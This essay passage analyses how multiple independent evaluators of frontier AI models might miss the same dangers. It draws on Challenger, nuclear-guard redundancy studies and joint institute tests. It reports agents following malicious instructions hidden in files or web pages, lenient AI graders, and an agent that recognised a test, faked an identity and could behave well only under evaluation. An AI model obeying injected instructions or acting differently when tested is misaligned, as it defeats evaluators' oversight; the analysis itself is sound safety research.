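Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both type I and type II errors and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. For a shuttle launch, a type I error is launching an unsafe shuttle and a type II error is holding back a safe one. An agency can arrange its reviewers in series, where all of them must approve the launch, or in parallel, where approval from any one is enough. Reviewers in series prevent more unsafe launches but hold back more safe ones, and reviewers in parallel do the opposite. Adding another office can therefore make either error more likely, depending on whether it is added in series or in parallel.

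NASA's procedures called for a long series of reviews. In a conference call the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had invited a safety or quality-assurance specialist to the call, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' objections. The model charter's rule that members publish without approval would help such objections reach the people making the decision, but it would not give the objectors the power to block a launch.

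Political pressure can also change which error an agency fears more. Heimann's *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (2005) describes "cycles of failure" in which organisations suffer one catastrophe after another. NASA strengthened its safety offices after 1986 but lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Investigators again found that the safety staff lacked independence, partly because the shuttle programme paid for much of their work. A federation could follow the same pattern, since its members might well vote to replace a veto with majority rule after several years of false alarms.

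### When reviewers rely on one another

Reviewers may work less carefully if they know that others will check the same thing. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this effect "social shirking" in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He also described two other ways extra guards can backfire. One is a common-mode error, since each new guard might be a traitor who lets the attackers in, much as an extra engine on an aircraft might catch fire and destroy the plane. The other is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

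All three could affect AI evaluators. Each additional group with access to a model increases the risk of theft. A developer with three favourable reports might release a model it would have held back with only one. And a group short of time might skip a tedious test because another group usually runs it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that shirking matters but shows that the harm depends heavily on how much guards shirk. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn considers this implausible, since many sites employ far more than six guards. If each extra guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, the force soon becomes almost certain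 to succeed as guards are added.

The same assumptions give very different results for AI reviewers. If each reviewer catches 80 per cent of dangers alone, and each colleague lowers that by 15 percentage points, three reviewers together miss 12.5 per cent, slightly more than two would. If each colleague instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective, three miss only about 2 per cent. Both results are better than the 20 per cent that one reviewer misses, but the first is far above the 0.8 per cent given by Landau's arithmetic.

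People can also be braver in a group. Bunn cites interviews in which some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, an evaluator that has to confront a powerful developer alone may soften its report, but it may be more willing to publish if it expects other members to report the same danger.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three problems in a computer simulation. Only common-mode errors made security worse by themselves. In the model, managers responded to falling security by hiring more guards, which overstretched vetting and let in more traitors, so security fell further. Shirking wasted effort and increased the damage from traitors. Overcompensation did no direct harm but left the system more exposed to traitors. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation from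 Sagan's own hypotheses and kept vetting capacity fixed, so it shows how the problems could interact but not how common they are.

Bunn suggests settling the question by staging mock attacks and recording how forces of different sizes perform. Evaluators could do something similar by giving a model with a planted fault to one group on some occasions and to three on others. They should not tell the groups how many others are looking, because the groups might relax if they knew.

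### How alike AI evaluators are

NRC analysts look for components that share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because these are likely to fail together. AI evaluators share donors and a small pool of experts, which may lead them to overlook the same dangers, though the evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. There is firmer evidence that they have similar access and use similar tools.

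Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, so they can question a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. They also tend to get little technical information and only days to work. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI, for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limits make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and if they apply to every evaluator, they are a common cause of such misses. Three groups that can only question a model will probably all miss an ability that shows up only after further training.

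The model charter could make this worse, because any gap in its common access terms would leave every member with the same blind spot. The drafters could keep the common terms as a minimum and use the lottery, rather than the developer's choice, to give one member deeper access to each model.

Shared software probably also leads reviewers to make the same mistakes. In guidance published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points evaluators to Inspect, a British testing program, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one. Both come with many public tests installed, which saves small groups a lot of work. But developers may have trained their models on those tests, which would distort everybody's results in the same way. The network warns of this, and also that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

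### What happened when institutes tested the same models

The government institutes in the network have run several joint tests, which are the best public evidence of how different teams' results compare. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions.

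On the mathematics problems, Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9 per cent and the Americans 96.4. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and how long it let them run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. This is a small but clear example of what Landau had in mind, because Singapore, working alone, would have had little reason to look for the fault.

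The gap on the reading test was harder to remove. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, the highest score would have been the most informative, because it comes closest to what a determined user could get out of the model. A majority vote would tend to favour the middle score, which would have understated the danger.

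Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise tested agents. The network presented the results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives them in full. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely. On average, one of the two agents behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent.

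Two further AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human graders checked their grades. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans about 15 to 36 per cent of the time and the other 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both AI graders classed the request as harmless. Evaluators that all rely on the same kind of grader would make the same mistake. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.

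Seah and colleagues had learned from the previous round to keep the AI graders' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet, so that the verdicts would not influence the human graders. A charter could likewise have each member file its conclusion before seeing anyone else's. In the imagined dispute, Alder and Birch could easily do this, but Cedar could not, because its job was to explain why the other two disagreed.

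In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two openly available models on two sets of puzzles. They varied the instructions, the tools, the length of each attempt and the randomness of the models' answers. Most of these changes made little difference, although more randomness made one model do worse. The choice of puzzle set mattered far more. This suggests that three evaluators who run the same tests with slightly different settings add little to one another's findings, and supports the model charter's rule that members choose their own methods.

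Luck also mattered. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not in others. An evaluator that tested the model once on each puzzle could have missed many of the model's abilities. A second evaluator would have helped here, but so would repeating the test, which takes fewer resources. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that.

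Another result is more worrying for a federation. In English alone, at least seven responses suggested that the agent had recognised the test as a simulation. In one, the agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that people should use such simulations responsibly. A model that recognises tests could behave well for every evaluator, so all of them could miss the same problem, however much their funding and staff differed.

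The institutes have since followed up some of these findings. The Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly tested whether agents leak data in routine use, when nobody is attacking them (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

None of these exercises can show how many dangers several reviewers would miss. The institutes set out to improve their methods, and said that the results were not the main point. They also worked closely together, and Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so agreement between the participants is not nine separate confirmations. Above all, nobody knew in advance which dangers the models contained, and a danger that every institute overlooked would not appear in any report.

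An exercise with known answers could measure this. Suppose the network planted 50 different dangers in test models, and three institutes, working separately, each missed ten. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of dangers missed by all three would be 0.4 (50 × 0.008). With β at 0.3, it would be about three. A federation could run such a test every few years and use the shared misses to decide which members should change their methods and what expertise to recruit next.
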